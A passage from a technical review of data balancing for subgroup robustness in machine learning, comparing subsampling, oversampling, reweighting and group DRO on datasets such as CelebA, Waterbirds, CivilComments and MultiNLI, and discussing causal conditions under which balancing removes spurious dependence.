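- The mix of classes differs between training and test data, but the cases within each class look the same in both.

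They also prove that subsampling achieves the same rate. Their algorithm discards the surplus examples, divides the interval into about $n_{\min}^{1/3}$ bins and gives each bin its majority label. Its excess risk is at most a constant divided by $n_{\min}^{1/3}$. In the worst case, then, an algorithm that uses all the data can improve on this one by at most a constant factor.

Because of the cube root, halving the bound takes eight times as many examples of the smaller class. The bound is only 0.036% for 100 examples, so it helps identify which data matter but is of little use for predicting how large the error will be in practice.

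A second theorem covers groups whose inputs differ but whose correct labels follow the same rule. Here the majority can be useful, depending on how much the two groups' inputs overlap. If the overlap is $\tau$, from 0 for groups with nothing in common to 1 for identical groups, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{200\left(n_{\min}(2-\tau)+n_{\text{maj}}\tau\right)^{1/3}}$$

The expression in brackets acts as an effective number of examples. With 10,000 majority and 100 minority examples, it changes as follows.

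| Overlap between the groups | Effective number of examples |
|---|---|
| 0% | 200 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 10% | 1,190 |
| 100% | 10,100 |

The case for subsampling is strong when the overlap is well below the ratio of minority to majority examples, which is 1% here. Chatterji and colleagues consider a high overlap unlikely in real datasets, but they don't measure it. At 10% overlap, the majority data are already very useful, and their proof that subsampling is optimal no longer applies.

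They tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs, starting with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs and using methods that already weighted the loss towards dogs. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about six percentage points. Adding only cats raised it little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in the original 5-to-1 ratio was less than two points better than adding only dogs. This is one small experiment on two classes, but it is evidence against collecting more data without regard to class proportions.

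The theorem concerns the worst case, so an algorithm can do better when more is known about the data. For example, Stromberg and colleagues model last-layer retraining with normally distributed inputs and find that the best weights outperform subsampling, especially when data are scarce. This is compatible with the theorem because assuming normality is much stronger than assuming that densities change gradually.

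### Group labels in the validation data

A common objection to Idrissi and colleagues' results is that all seven methods depended on group labels, even those that didn't use them in training, because the researchers tuned every method by worst-group accuracy on held-out data. When they tuned by average accuracy instead, every method did much worse.

| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
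|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Class oversampling | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Group oversampling | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Group subsampling lost the least and did better than group DRO. But it uses group labels in training, and a developer who has those labels could probably label some validation data too. For a developer with no group labels, the relevant rows are ordinary training and class oversampling. LaBonte and colleagues add that, without such extensive tuning, class oversampling and class reweighting may do no better on the worst group than leaving the classes unbalanced.

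In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, including chest X-rays and clinical notes, and trained more than 10,000 models. When they had no group labels for validation, they chose models by accuracy on the worst class, which requires only class labels. On average, this lowered worst-group accuracy by less than two percentage points compared with choosing models with group labels.

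They also tested rules for when to stop training, on six of the datasets. Stopping when worst-class accuracy peaked gave results 1.8 points below the best achievable, while stopping when overall accuracy peaked gave results 15 points below. The worst-class rule lost 5 points on CelebA, so it only partly replaces group labels. The rule probably works because the worst group often belongs to the smaller class, as blond men do, and a model chosen for overall accuracy tends to do poorly on that class.

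When neither the training nor the validation data had group labels, sampling the classes equally often raised average worst-group accuracy across the 12 datasets from 59.9% to 64.3%. Last-layer retraining on class-balanced data reached 66.2%. The lack of group labels therefore reduces the benefit of balancing but doesn't eliminate it.

Yang and colleagues also found that models with better worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of the cases assigned to a class that belong to it. In a medical setting, this could mean that a model finds more of the sick patients in a neglected group but also raises more false alarms.

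### MultiNLI and other exceptions

Group DRO beats the next best method on MultiNLI by more than eight percentage points, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is poorly suited to this dataset. Only 7.1% of the training pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, so a network can't do well by relying on such words and has to learn to compare sentences anyway. Group subsampling keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs, and in their view this loss of data outweighs the benefit of removing a weak shortcut.

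They illustrate this with a hand-picked example. In the first sentence, a narrator examines coffee cups while remembering who had brought a woman her coffee. In the second, the narrator examines the cups but has forgotten who prepared it. The network trained with group DRO responded strongly to the word "remembering" and correctly labelled the pair a contradiction, but the networks trained on balanced data missed the contradiction. One example can't establish the explanation, but it shows the kind of detail that a network might fail to learn from less data.

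More recent evidence also suggests that equally sized groups are not the best mix for MultiNLI. Hill and colleagues varied the group balance of the training and held-out data and found that worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size. They explain the drop by citing an earlier finding that the best mix for the dataset has more examples from the majority groups.

Kirichenko and colleagues balanced only the data for the last layer and reached 74.7% on MultiNLI. This is better than the 68.9% from subsampling the whole training set, though the settings differed, and it is still below group DRO.

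Subsampling also loses more accuracy when each class has few examples to begin with. Chatterji and colleagues collected published results on imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Subsampling reached 84.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.8% for the best method, and 53.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 59.5%.

Whether balancing helps also depends on the kind of imbalance. Yang and colleagues grouped their datasets by main problem and compared ordinary training with training that applied balancing only to the last layer.

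| Dominant problem in the training data | Change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One class is rare | +11.9 |
| An attribute goes with the label | +8.1 |
| An attribute value is rare | 0.0 |
| Some groups are missing from training | −0.4 |

They class MultiNLI among the datasets where an attribute value is rare. The zero needs careful interpretation, though, because their results, unless they state otherwise, are for developers without group labels. Those developers can balance only the classes, so a dataset with rare attributes but equal classes leaves them nothing to balance. The last row shows a firmer limit, since reweighting or discarding data can't supply examples of a group that the data don't contain.

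### How close to equal the groups must be

Training on equal numbers from each group may often be sufficient without being necessary. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how a linear classifier performs on balanced test data after training on different mixes of four groups. In their model, the core and spurious features are normally distributed and equally informative. They tried 49 values for each of the three quantities that define a mix, or 117,649 mixes in all.

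Training on four groups of equal size gave an average accuracy of 92.1% across the groups. A tenth of the mixes reached at least 91.8%, including some that were far from equal. A developer who can't afford fully balanced data may therefore get most of the benefit from a cheaper mix. Pan and colleagues also derive the direction in which to add data for the fastest improvement.

However, average accuracy can hide gaps between groups. In the same model, a classifier that gives the spurious feature a tenth of the core feature's weight averages 91.8% accuracy, which just meets their threshold. Its accuracy is 93.9% on the groups where the spurious feature agrees with the label and 89.7% on the groups where it doesn't. With equal groups, accuracy is 92.1% on all four. Mixes that look equivalent in average accuracy can therefore differ by more than two percentage points in accuracy on the worst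 group.

It may also be possible to discard far fewer examples than balancing requires. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) presents a method that estimates how each training example affects accuracy on the worst group and removes the most harmful ones. A small number of examples often accounted for much of the worst group's error. On a CelebA task involving age, the method achieved a lower worst-group error than balancing, which removed 2.4 times as many examples.

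## Discarding examples or repeating them

The three ways of balancing have the same training objective on average. Whether a developer equalises the classes in CelebA by discarding non-blond photographs, drawing blond ones more often or weighting their loss, blond photographs account for half of that objective and blond men for 2.9%. LaBonte and colleagues cite a proof that, with unlimited data, group subsampling and group oversampling share the same best classifier. With real datasets, however, the methods can produce very different networks. In tests by Idrissi and colleagues, class subsampling and class oversampling ended 16 percentage points apart on CivilComments, with ordinary training in between.

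### Gains that fade during training

LaBonte and colleagues compared three kinds of class balancing (subsampling, oversampling and reweighting) on ConvNeXt-V2 for the image datasets and BERT for CivilComments, using the largest model of each type. They trained the networks until the training loss was almost zero. On CelebA and CivilComments, oversampling and reweighting first raised worst-group accuracy, but the gain disappeared with further training, which they call a catastrophic collapse. Class subsampling avoided the collapse on CelebA.

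They believe that the network overfits the small group inside the small class, which in CelebA means blond men. Over the 20 passes they used on CelebA, class oversampling shows the network each blond photograph about 67 times and each non-blond one about 12 times. Blond women are repeated as often as blond men, but there are 22,880 of them, and a rule that fits most of them will also work on new ones. The 1,387 blond men are exceptions to the shortcut of predicting non-blond hair from a male face, so a network that relies on the shortcut has to memorise them.

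Repetition may only partly explain the collapse, because weights and repeats lose their influence once a network fits every example. The set of distinct photographs still matters, and subsampling changes that set while oversampling doesn't. A fully fitted network trained with oversampling should therefore perform much like one trained on unbalanced data, and the collapse did end at about that level.

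When Hill and colleagues repeated the comparison using group labels to balance the data, oversampling and reweighting again lost much of their worst-group accuracy during training on CelebA and CivilComments. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy collapsed under group reweighting but not under group oversampling, although the two have the same objective on average. A plausible reason is that reweighting leaves rare examples unevenly spread across batches. Pairs labelled as entailment with a negation word make up 0.7% of the data, so under reweighting about four in five batches of 32 contain none, and the occasional batch that does contain one causes a sudden large update. Oversampling puts about five such pairs in every batch.

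Average accuracy is a poor indicator of these problems. Hill and colleagues found that it was high and nearly identical across the class-balancing methods, even where worst-group accuracy differed widely.

### Which groups shrink

Class subsampling discards random examples from the larger class, so every group in that class shrinks by the same factor on average, while the groups in the smaller class keep all their examples. The table gives the number of training examples in each group before and after subsampling, with the reduced counts averaged over the random choice of examples.

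| Dataset | Group | All data | After class subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1,057 |
| | landbirds on water | 184 | 56 |
| | waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 |
| | waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,057 |
| CelebA | non-blond women | 71,629 | 12,550 |
| | non-blond men | 66,874 | 11,717 |
| | blond women | 22,880 | 22,880 |
| | blond men | 1,387 | 1,387 |
| CivilComments | harmless, no identity named | 148,186 | 18,958 |
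| | harmless, identity named | 90,337 | 11,557 |
| | toxic, no identity named | 12,731 | 12,731 |
| | toxic, identity named | 17,784 | 17,784 |

Balancing the classes in Waterbirds by discarding examples cuts the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113, the number of waterbirds. Only 184 of the original landbirds had a water background, and about 56 of those remain. The share of water-background photographs that show a landbird therefore falls from 14.8% to 5.0%. A network that uses water to predict a waterbird then has far fewer counterexamples in its training data, which would explain the lower worst-group accuracy that LaBonte and colleagues found.

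Class subsampling cuts the non-blond photographs in CelebA from 138,503 to 24,267. Non-blond men and non-blond women are both large groups, so neither becomes scarce. All 1,387 photographs of blond men are kept, and their share of the data rises from 0.9% to 2.9%, which helps explain why class subsampling worked best on CelebA.

Class subsampling is promising when all the small groups belong to the smaller class, but risky when the larger class contains one.

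CivilComments doesn't fit the rule so well. Its larger class has no small group, yet Idrissi and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 51.2% with class subsampling, against 61.3% with no balancing. Their suggestion that subsampling can discard most of a tiny group doesn't explain this, because the smallest group in CivilComments still has more than 11,000 comments after subsampling.

A better explanation may be that balancing the classes makes identity words predict toxicity. In the full data, most comments that name an identity are harmless, but after balancing, 61% of them are toxic. A network then needs many harmless examples to learn when an identity word is irrelevant. Oversampling keeps all 90,337 harmless comments that name an identity, while subsampling discards seven in eight. This is a guess, and testing it would require accuracies for each group.

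The ten-point gap on CivilComments is too large to be noise, but some smaller differences in those tests are not. On MultiNLI, where the classes are already almost equal, class subsampling discards only 309 of 206,175 pairs, so it should score about the same as ordinary training. It scored 64.9%, while ordinary training scored 67.6%. Tuning and random variation alone can therefore produce gaps of about three points. Class subsampling's 3.1-point loss on Waterbirds in the same tests is about that size, so the evidence of harm there comes mostly from LaBonte and colleagues.

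### Mixing the two methods

A developer can combine subsampling and oversampling if the first discards too many examples and the second repeats too many. LaBonte and colleagues first discard examples from the larger class until it outnumbers the smaller one by a chosen ratio, such as 2 to 1, and then draw from the two classes equally often. Choosing a ratio of 1 to 1 is the same as subsampling alone, and keeping the dataset's original ratio is the same as oversampling alone.

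For Waterbirds, the best ratio was 2 to 1:

| Method | Landbirds kept | Of these, on water | Draws of each waterbird photograph per draw of each landbird one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class subsampling | 1,113 | 56 | 1 |
| Mixture, 2 to 1 | 2,226 | 111 | 2 |
| Class oversampling | 3,682 | 184 | 3.3 |

The mixture had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%) and on CivilComments (77.6%, at a ratio of 3 to 1). On CelebA, class subsampling still did better, at 74.1%, though the mixture greatly reduced the collapse.

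The method seems to require discarding some data. LaBonte and colleagues also tried keeping the whole dataset and drawing the larger class twice as often as the smaller one. This worked less well, and they point out that it corrects the class imbalance only partly.

It is less clear how much the mixture adds. On Waterbirds, class oversampling reached 79.9%, only 1.2 points below the mixture. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, which has 642 test photographs, the difference is about eight photographs. *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the mixture's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 69.2% with the smallest ConvNeXt-V2 to 81.1% with the largest, so the choice of network mattered about ten times as much as the choice between the mixture and oversampling.

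Careful tuning can also make the mixture unnecessary. Idrissi and colleagues tested plain class oversampling with an older network and well-chosen settings. It beat the mixture by five points on Waterbirds and beat class subsampling by nine on CelebA, but trailed the mixture by ten on CivilComments. Because the networks and settings differ, these gaps don't show which method is better, but they suggest that the collapse comes more from long training with default settings than from oversampling itself.

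The mixture does have the practical advantage that its ratio can be chosen without group labels. LaBonte and colleagues selected the same method and ratio on all three datasets whether they used worst-class or worst-group accuracy on held-out data. When they used a different score that also needs no group labels, they selected oversampling on Waterbirds, which did 1.2 points worse.

### Penalties and early stopping

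A strong L2 penalty or early stopping can preserve the effect of reweighting and oversampling. To measure how much each method depends on the penalty and early stopping, Idrissi and colleagues repeated model selection with only a weak penalty and no early stopping. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | Penalty and stopping point tuned | Weak penalty, no early stopping |
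|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Class subsampling | 69.6% | 61.1% |
| Class oversampling | 76.2% | 69.7% |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Group oversampling | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 70.2% |

With tuning, group subsampling and group oversampling perform equally well. Without it, group oversampling loses 12 points and is little better than ordinary training, while group subsampling loses 1.5. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first, partly for this reason. Their results support that advice only for group subsampling, since class subsampling lost 8.5 points.

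The L2 penalty is an unreliable fix. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton found that it kept the weights effective, while dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* repeated their experiments and confirmed this. However, it found that the L2 penalty helped only when the training data were balanced, but developers who need the weights have unbalanced data. Xu and colleagues show in theoretical work that strong penalties and early stopping do keep the weights effective, but also change the margins, and the new margins may not carry over better to new cases.

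Early stopping has a further effect that makes oversampling resemble subsampling. Oversampling draws examples at random with replacement, so in a short run the network sees the rare ones many times and some of the common ones never. After $k$ draws from a group of $N$ examples, the expected number of different examples seen is

$$N\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^k\right)$$

Idrissi and colleagues say that their best group-oversampled network for CelebA stopped after three passes and had seen only 44% of the majority examples. That figure seems to be for a single pass. If a pass makes 162,770 draws, a quarter of them from each group, the network sees 43% of the non-blond women in one pass and 82% in three. It also sees each blond man about 29 times per pass. Oversampling therefore resembles subsampling at first, but the resemblance fades quickly with more passes.

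### Choosing weights for the last layer

Weights can also work when only the last layer is retrained, because a linear classifier with few parameters often can't fit every example. Retraining only the last layer also avoids the instability of training a whole network on repeated examples, which is why it could rescue badly balanced networks in the tests by Hill and colleagues.

In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg and colleagues showed that the usual weight, the ratio of the class sizes, is too small unless data are plentiful. Their equations for the squared loss also show why. A weight of $\rho$ on the smaller class has the effect of a weight of only

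$$\frac{\rho+\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is zero with unlimited data and grows with the number of parameters per example. It reflects how far the classifier can bend to fit individual examples. When $\lambda$ is very large, the effective weight is close to 1 whatever the developer chooses, which is how weights fade in large models.

In the earlier example, the smaller class has 20% of the data, so the usual weight is 4. With 0.3 parameters per example, that weight has the effect of a weight of 2.3, and the classifier still favours the larger class. Raising the weight to 13 makes $\lambda$ equal to 3, so the effective weight is $(13+3)/(1+3) = 4$, as intended.

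The same theory allows a comparison with subsampling. Discarding 60% of the data to make these classes the same size multiplies the number of parameters per example by 2.5, which makes the classifier noisier. If the classes are far enough apart that the error would be 2.3% with unlimited data, the theory predicts the following errors in each class.

| Parameters per example | Error with the best weight | Error with class subsampling |
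|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| 0.2 | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.3 | 8.4% | 17.9% |
| 0.39 | 12.2% | 38.8% |

Both methods treat the two classes equally, but subsampling has a much higher error when data are scarce. These figures apply to normally distributed features with the same spread in every direction.

To see whether the theory helps in practice, Stromberg and colleagues finetuned a ResNet34 to recognise straight hair in CelebA, where 21% of the photographs show it. They then retrained the last layer on small random samples of held-out photographs, ten times for each sample size. They did the same for aeroplanes and trucks from CIFAR-10, with aeroplanes making up 9% of the images.

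The formula depends on what counts as a parameter. A standard ResNet34 passes 512 features to its last layer. If all of them count, even 1,000 photographs would be too few for any weight to equalise the errors on straight hair. But most of those features carry almost no information. Stromberg and colleagues counted the combinations of features needed to capture 99% of the variation, and found three for CelebA and two for CIFAR-10. With those counts and 20 photographs, the formula gives a weight of 5.3 for straight hair, compared with the usual ratio of 3.8, and 21.5 for aeroplanes, compared with 10.1.

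At that sample size, the corrected weights gave a clearly lower worst-class error than the usual ones. They didn't exactly match the best weight on CelebA, and the CIFAR-10 results vary a lot because a sample of 20 contains only one or two aeroplanes. Stromberg and colleagues call their way of counting dimensions rather heuristic. The correction matters little when data are plentiful. With 1,000 photographs, the formula's weight for straight hair is again 3.8.

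For groups, however, the evidence favors discarding examples. When Hill and colleagues balanced the groups in the held-out data, subsampling consistently beat oversampling and reweighting on CelebA, whichever method they had used to train the network. If they used the usual ratios of group sizes as weights, those weights were too small according to the theory. Nobody seems to have tested whether reweighting with corrected group weights would match subsampling.

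### Stopping early and learning the minority

Advice to stop training early seems to conflict with research on how slowly networks learn about small groups. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) study ordinary training on unbalanced data. They split the loss into majority and minority parts, then compare the stereotypical predictor, which minimises only the majority's loss, with the representative predictor, which minimises the total loss.

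When the minority is small enough, every representative predictor provably has a stereotypical one very close to it. In a ResNet18 trained on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with a 3% minority, the distance between the two was only 0.6% of the size of the parameters. Training still took an average of 469 passes over the data to cover that distance, because the loss is almost flat between them.

They also prove a lower bound on the extra training. Suppose training has arrived at the stereotypical predictor, and the aim is to reduce the remaining distance to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of what it was. The time this takes is at least

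$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\Lambda$ is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss. If $\Lambda$ is 1 and each step has size 0.01, covering 99% of the distance takes about 460 steps. The size of the minority doesn't appear in this bound, and the bound applies to an unlucky path that runs straight into the stereotype. To find out how the delay depends on imbalance, they had to run experiments.

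Bachoc and colleagues cut one CIFAR-10 class to a fraction of its 5,000 images. They then measured how much longer a ResNet18 took to reach 90% training accuracy on that class than to reach 90% overall.

| Share of the rare class kept | Extra training needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 292% |
| 10% | 164% |
| 30% | 113% |
| 80% | none |

If overall accuracy reached 90% after 20 passes through the data, a network trained on 50 photographs of the rare class would need about 78 passes to reach 90% on that class. On census data in which high-income women made up 3% of the examples, the delay was 416%. Bachoc and colleagues conclude that early stopping tends to produce stereotypes, and they recommend longer training and larger networks.

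Differences in training method explain most of the conflict. Bachoc and colleagues left the data unbalanced, so the minority contributed very little to each update. Balancing increases that contribution, and the network learns the rare cases sooner, as in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's experiment with weighted digits. On the image datasets, the stopping points that Idrissi and colleagues selected by worst-group accuracy are consistent with this explanation. The table gives the average number of passes in the best setting for each method.

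| Dataset | Longest run allowed | Ordinary training | Class oversampling | Group oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 60 | 40 | 19 | 6 |
| Waterbirds | 360 | 257 | 109 | 3 |
| CivilComments | 7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| MultiNLI | 7 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.0 |

On CelebA and Waterbirds, ordinary training performed best after a long run, while group oversampling performed best after a very short one. The learning rates and batch sizes also differ between methods, so balancing may not explain all of the difference. The text datasets show no such pattern, perhaps because seven passes through the data are too few for training lengths to vary much.

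The two lines of work also use "learning" in different senses. Bachoc and colleagues mostly measured training accuracy, which a network can raise by memorising examples, as the CelebA networks did with blond men. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the minority is a whole class and there is no shortcut that works for all the other examples, so longer training is less likely to do harm. They acknowledge that spurious correlations in overparameterised models could weaken their advice.

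When developers can balance only the classes, blond men still make up 2.9% of the objective, so the network may learn about them late. But repeating blond photographs already encourages it to memorise. The 19 passes for class oversampling on CelebA suggest that the best stopping point is a compromise between these two problems.

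## When balancing removes the wrong dependence

A developer can balance the data, stop training at the right moment and still get a model that relies on the attribute. Idrissi and colleagues found that equalizing group sizes improved results on the standard datasets, but equal numbers only ensure that the attribute alone no longer helps predict the label in the training data. Whether the model ignores the attribute depends on how the data were generated. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) worked out when balancing is enough in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*.

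### Joint balancing

They study joint balancing, which gives each example with label $y$ and attribute $z$ the weight

$$\frac{P(Y=y)\,P(Z=z)}{P(Y=y,\,Z=z)}$$

The numerator is the share of the data the group would have if label and attribute were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. In CelebA, 14.9% of the training photographs show blond people and 41.9% show men. If hair colour were unrelated to gender, 6.25% would show blond men. The actual share is 0.85%, so each photograph of a blond man gets a weight of about 7.3.

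| Group | Share of the data | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 0.85% | 7.3 | 6.25% |
| Non-blond men | 41.1% | 0.87 | 35.7% |
| Blond women | 14.1% | 0.62 | 8.7% |
| Non-blond women | 44.0% | 1.12 | 49.4% |

After weighting, 14.9% of the men and the same share of the women are blond, so gender no longer predicts hair colour. Group balancing also breaks this link, but it gives every group a quarter of the data, whereas joint balancing keeps the overall shares of blond people and of men. Subsampling, oversampling and reweighting can all achieve joint balance.

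Class balancing doesn't remove the dependence between the label and the attribute, and it can unbalance the attribute. In an example from Schrouff and colleagues, a quarter of the data has the positive label. All of those examples and a third of the rest have the attribute, so half of the data has it. After class balancing, two thirds of the data has it.

### Causal graphs

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Two variables with no arrow between them can still be correlated if a third influences both. For example, polar bears appear on snow in photographs partly because the photographer's location affects both the animal and the background. Schrouff and colleagues call a correlation purely spurious if it arises only from such a shared influence.

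They assume that an input has up to three parts:

- The core part goes with the label but not the attribute, like the outline of the bear.
- The attribute part goes with the attribute but not the label, like the snow.
- The mixed part depends on both, like fur whose colour varies with habitat.

A good model would use only the core part. With photographs or text, the developer can't separate the parts by hand and has to rely on training to do it.

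The direction of causation between label and features also matters. When a model recognises animals, the label causes the features, because the picture shows a bear's outline only if the animal is a bear. When a model predicts whether shoppers will find a review helpful, the features cause the label, because shoppers read the text and then rate it.

Schrouff and colleagues built data for four graphs. In each, a hidden cause influences both the label and the attribute, which creates the unwanted link between them.

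| Case | Other arrows in the graph | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes features | label → core part; attribute → attribute part | handwritten digits under red or blue noise |
| Features cause label | core part → label; attribute → attribute part | Amazon reviews with altered words |
| Second attribute | as in the first row, plus a second attribute that influences the input and shares hidden causes with the label and the first attribute | the digits, with a green cross added |
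| Mixed feature | label → core part; label and attribute → mixed part | the digits, with noise whose colour depends on both |

They tested each model on data like its own training data and on neutral data, where the label has no link to any attribute.

| Case | Training data | Accuracy, data like training | Accuracy, neutral data | Worst group, neutral data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes features | original | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
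| | jointly balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Features cause label | class-balanced | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| | jointly balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Second attribute | jointly balanced | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Mixed feature | jointly balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

**Label causes features.** A small network was trained to predict whether a digit was below 5. Red noise covered the top of the picture for 95% of the digits below 5 and 10% of the others, and blue noise covered the top of the remaining pictures, so colour alone gave the right answer about 92% of the time. Balancing worked well here, raising accuracy on the worst group from 38% to 84%. A linear classifier could no longer recover the colour from the network's features, with its accuracy falling from almost 100% before balancing to 49% after.

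Schrouff and colleagues tested balancing on a task where the features cause the label. A BERT model had to predict from a review's text whether shoppers had marked it as helpful. The researchers added suffixes to common words, so that "the" became "thexxxx" or "theyyyy", and linked the suffix to the helpfulness label through a hidden cause. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

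They also describe a large drop in accuracy, from 66% to 57%. But each model was tested on data like its own training data, where the class-balanced model could use the suffix. On the neutral data, the jointly balanced model was slightly more accurate, at 58.3% against 55.8%. Their experiments with a penalty, described below, provide stronger evidence of a loss in accuracy.

The second attribute was the position of the cross, which was on the right for 80% of the small digits and on the left for 90% of the large ones. Balancing the noise colour against the label succeeded, but the network then relied on the cross instead, and worst-group accuracy was 56%.

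**Mixed feature.** In training, one noise colour appeared only when the digit was small and the attribute was absent. Joint balancing doesn't change that, so every digit with that colour was still small. In the neutral test data, colour depended only on the attribute, so some large digits had that colour too. These large digits are presumably the group in which the network classified every picture wrongly. It must have classified about 90% of the other pictures correctly.

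The zero exaggerates the failure of balancing, because the test data changed both how the colour was generated and how often the label and attribute coincide. A small calculation by Schrouff and colleagues shows a milder problem without the first change. In it, the label and the attribute are independent coin tosses, and the only feature is on when either of them is on.

1. Three of the four combinations turn the feature on, and the label is positive in two of those three. The best prediction is therefore a 2/3 chance of a positive label when the feature is on, and 0 when it is off.
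2. Everyone with the attribute has the feature on, so their average prediction is 2/3.
3. Half of those without the attribute have the feature on, so their average prediction is 1/3.

The true rate is 1/2 in both groups. The data are perfectly balanced and the model is the best possible one, yet it overestimates the rate for one group and underestimates it for the other.

### The conditions for success

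Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing works if the original data meet two conditions:

1. Among examples with the same label, the core part is unrelated to the attribute.
2. Among examples with the same attribute, the rest of the input is unrelated to both the label and the core part.

Under these conditions, the model that minimises the loss on balanced data has the same error no matter how strongly the label and attribute are associated in new data, and no other model does better. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing can succeed without them. The guarantee covers only changes in the strength or direction of that association.

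The digits with coloured noise meet both conditions. The cross breaks the second because it carries information about the label even when the noise colour is fixed. The mixed feature also breaks the second condition. The reviews break the first, as an example will show.

Suppose half of all reviews are well written, and half are about books, with no connection between the two. Book readers rate more generously.

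| Share rated helpful | Well written | Badly written |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 90% | 50% |
| Other products | 50% | 10% |

Overall, readers rate 70% of book reviews helpful but only 30% of other reviews. Joint balancing therefore weights unhelpful book reviews and helpful reviews of other products by 1.67, and the rest by 0.71. Five in six of the unhelpful book reviews are badly written, and five in six of the helpful reviews of other products are well written. In the weighted data, 40% of book reviews and 60% of other reviews are well written. Balancing removes the link between category and rating but creates one between category and writing quality.

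In general, jointly balanced data need not match data generated by the same causal graph without the unwanted path. Schrouff and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where balancing made the label and attribute independent but made the core feature depend on the attribute.

The trained model must also come close to the ideal predictor, and balancing can't ensure that the network's features separate the core part from everything else. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that this is why last-layer retraining, by their account, worked for Kirichenko's group only with networks pretrained on large datasets. But that group's small network trained from scratch also recovered the core feature in most of the tests with two-part pictures.

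### When balancing spoils a regulariser

If a model trained on balanced data still does badly on some group, a developer may want to add a regulariser, a term in the loss that discourages unwanted solutions. Schrouff and colleagues tested one that penalises differences in the distribution of the model's outputs between attribute values, measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

In the book review example, this penalty works on the original data. Half of the reviews in each category are well written, so a model that judges only the writing gives similar outputs for both categories and incurs no penalty. In the balanced data, the shares of well-written reviews are 40% and 60%. The same model now gives different outputs for the two categories, and the penalty pushes it to discard information about the writing, which it should use.

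The Amazon experiment followed this pattern. Without balancing, medium to strong penalties made accuracy almost constant across test sets with different links between suffix and rating. After balancing, medium penalties made accuracy less constant. At similar penalty strengths, models trained on balanced data were also less accurate overall on the same test sets.

When the label causes the features, the appropriate penalty compares outputs only among examples with the same label. In theory, this penalty is compatible with balancing. It made little difference on the digits with coloured noise, where balancing had already succeeded, and it greatly improved worst-group accuracy with the mixed feature. With the green cross, the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy to chance, probably because the network came to rely on the cross alone.

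Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested more combinations in a setting where the label and the attribute both cause the image. They trained ResNet18 to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, with patients' sex matching the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. They split the network's features into one half for the diagnosis and one for sex, and penalized dependence between the halves. The table gives results on test images where the link between sex and diagnosis is reversed. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 50%.

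| Penalty | Original data | Group oversampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 84% |
| Distance correlation | 49% | 85% |
| Mutual information | 85% | 84% |
| MMD | 49% | 77% |

Müller and Berens conclude that the best models combine balancing with a penalty. On these X-rays, however, the combination gained one point over balancing alone, much less than the variation between training runs. It helped more on retinal scans with an artificial image filter as the attribute, where it scored 98%, compared with 90% for balancing alone.

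Adding MMD to balancing lowered the score by seven points, although theory predicts no conflict between the two for this graph. This may be because the MMD penalty gives the two halves of the features the same distribution, which doesn't stop them from carrying the same information. On handwritten digits, where writing style was the attribute, a simple classifier could still identify the style 98% of the time from the half meant to predict the label after the penalty was applied.

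### Several attributes at once

The green cross suggests balancing the second attribute as well. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of attributes matters. A second attribute split their data in half, and the first attribute matched the label in 95% of examples in one half and 80% in the other. In the CelebA version, the label was blond hair, the first attribute was gender and the second was smiling.

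A model that relies on gender will do better on the half where gender is the better guide. A developer who noticed this gap would probably try to balance the halves, but they were already equal in size and had equal shares of each label. The table gives averages over group DRO and oversampling.

| Groups used for training | Accuracy on the worse half | Gap between halves |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
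| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
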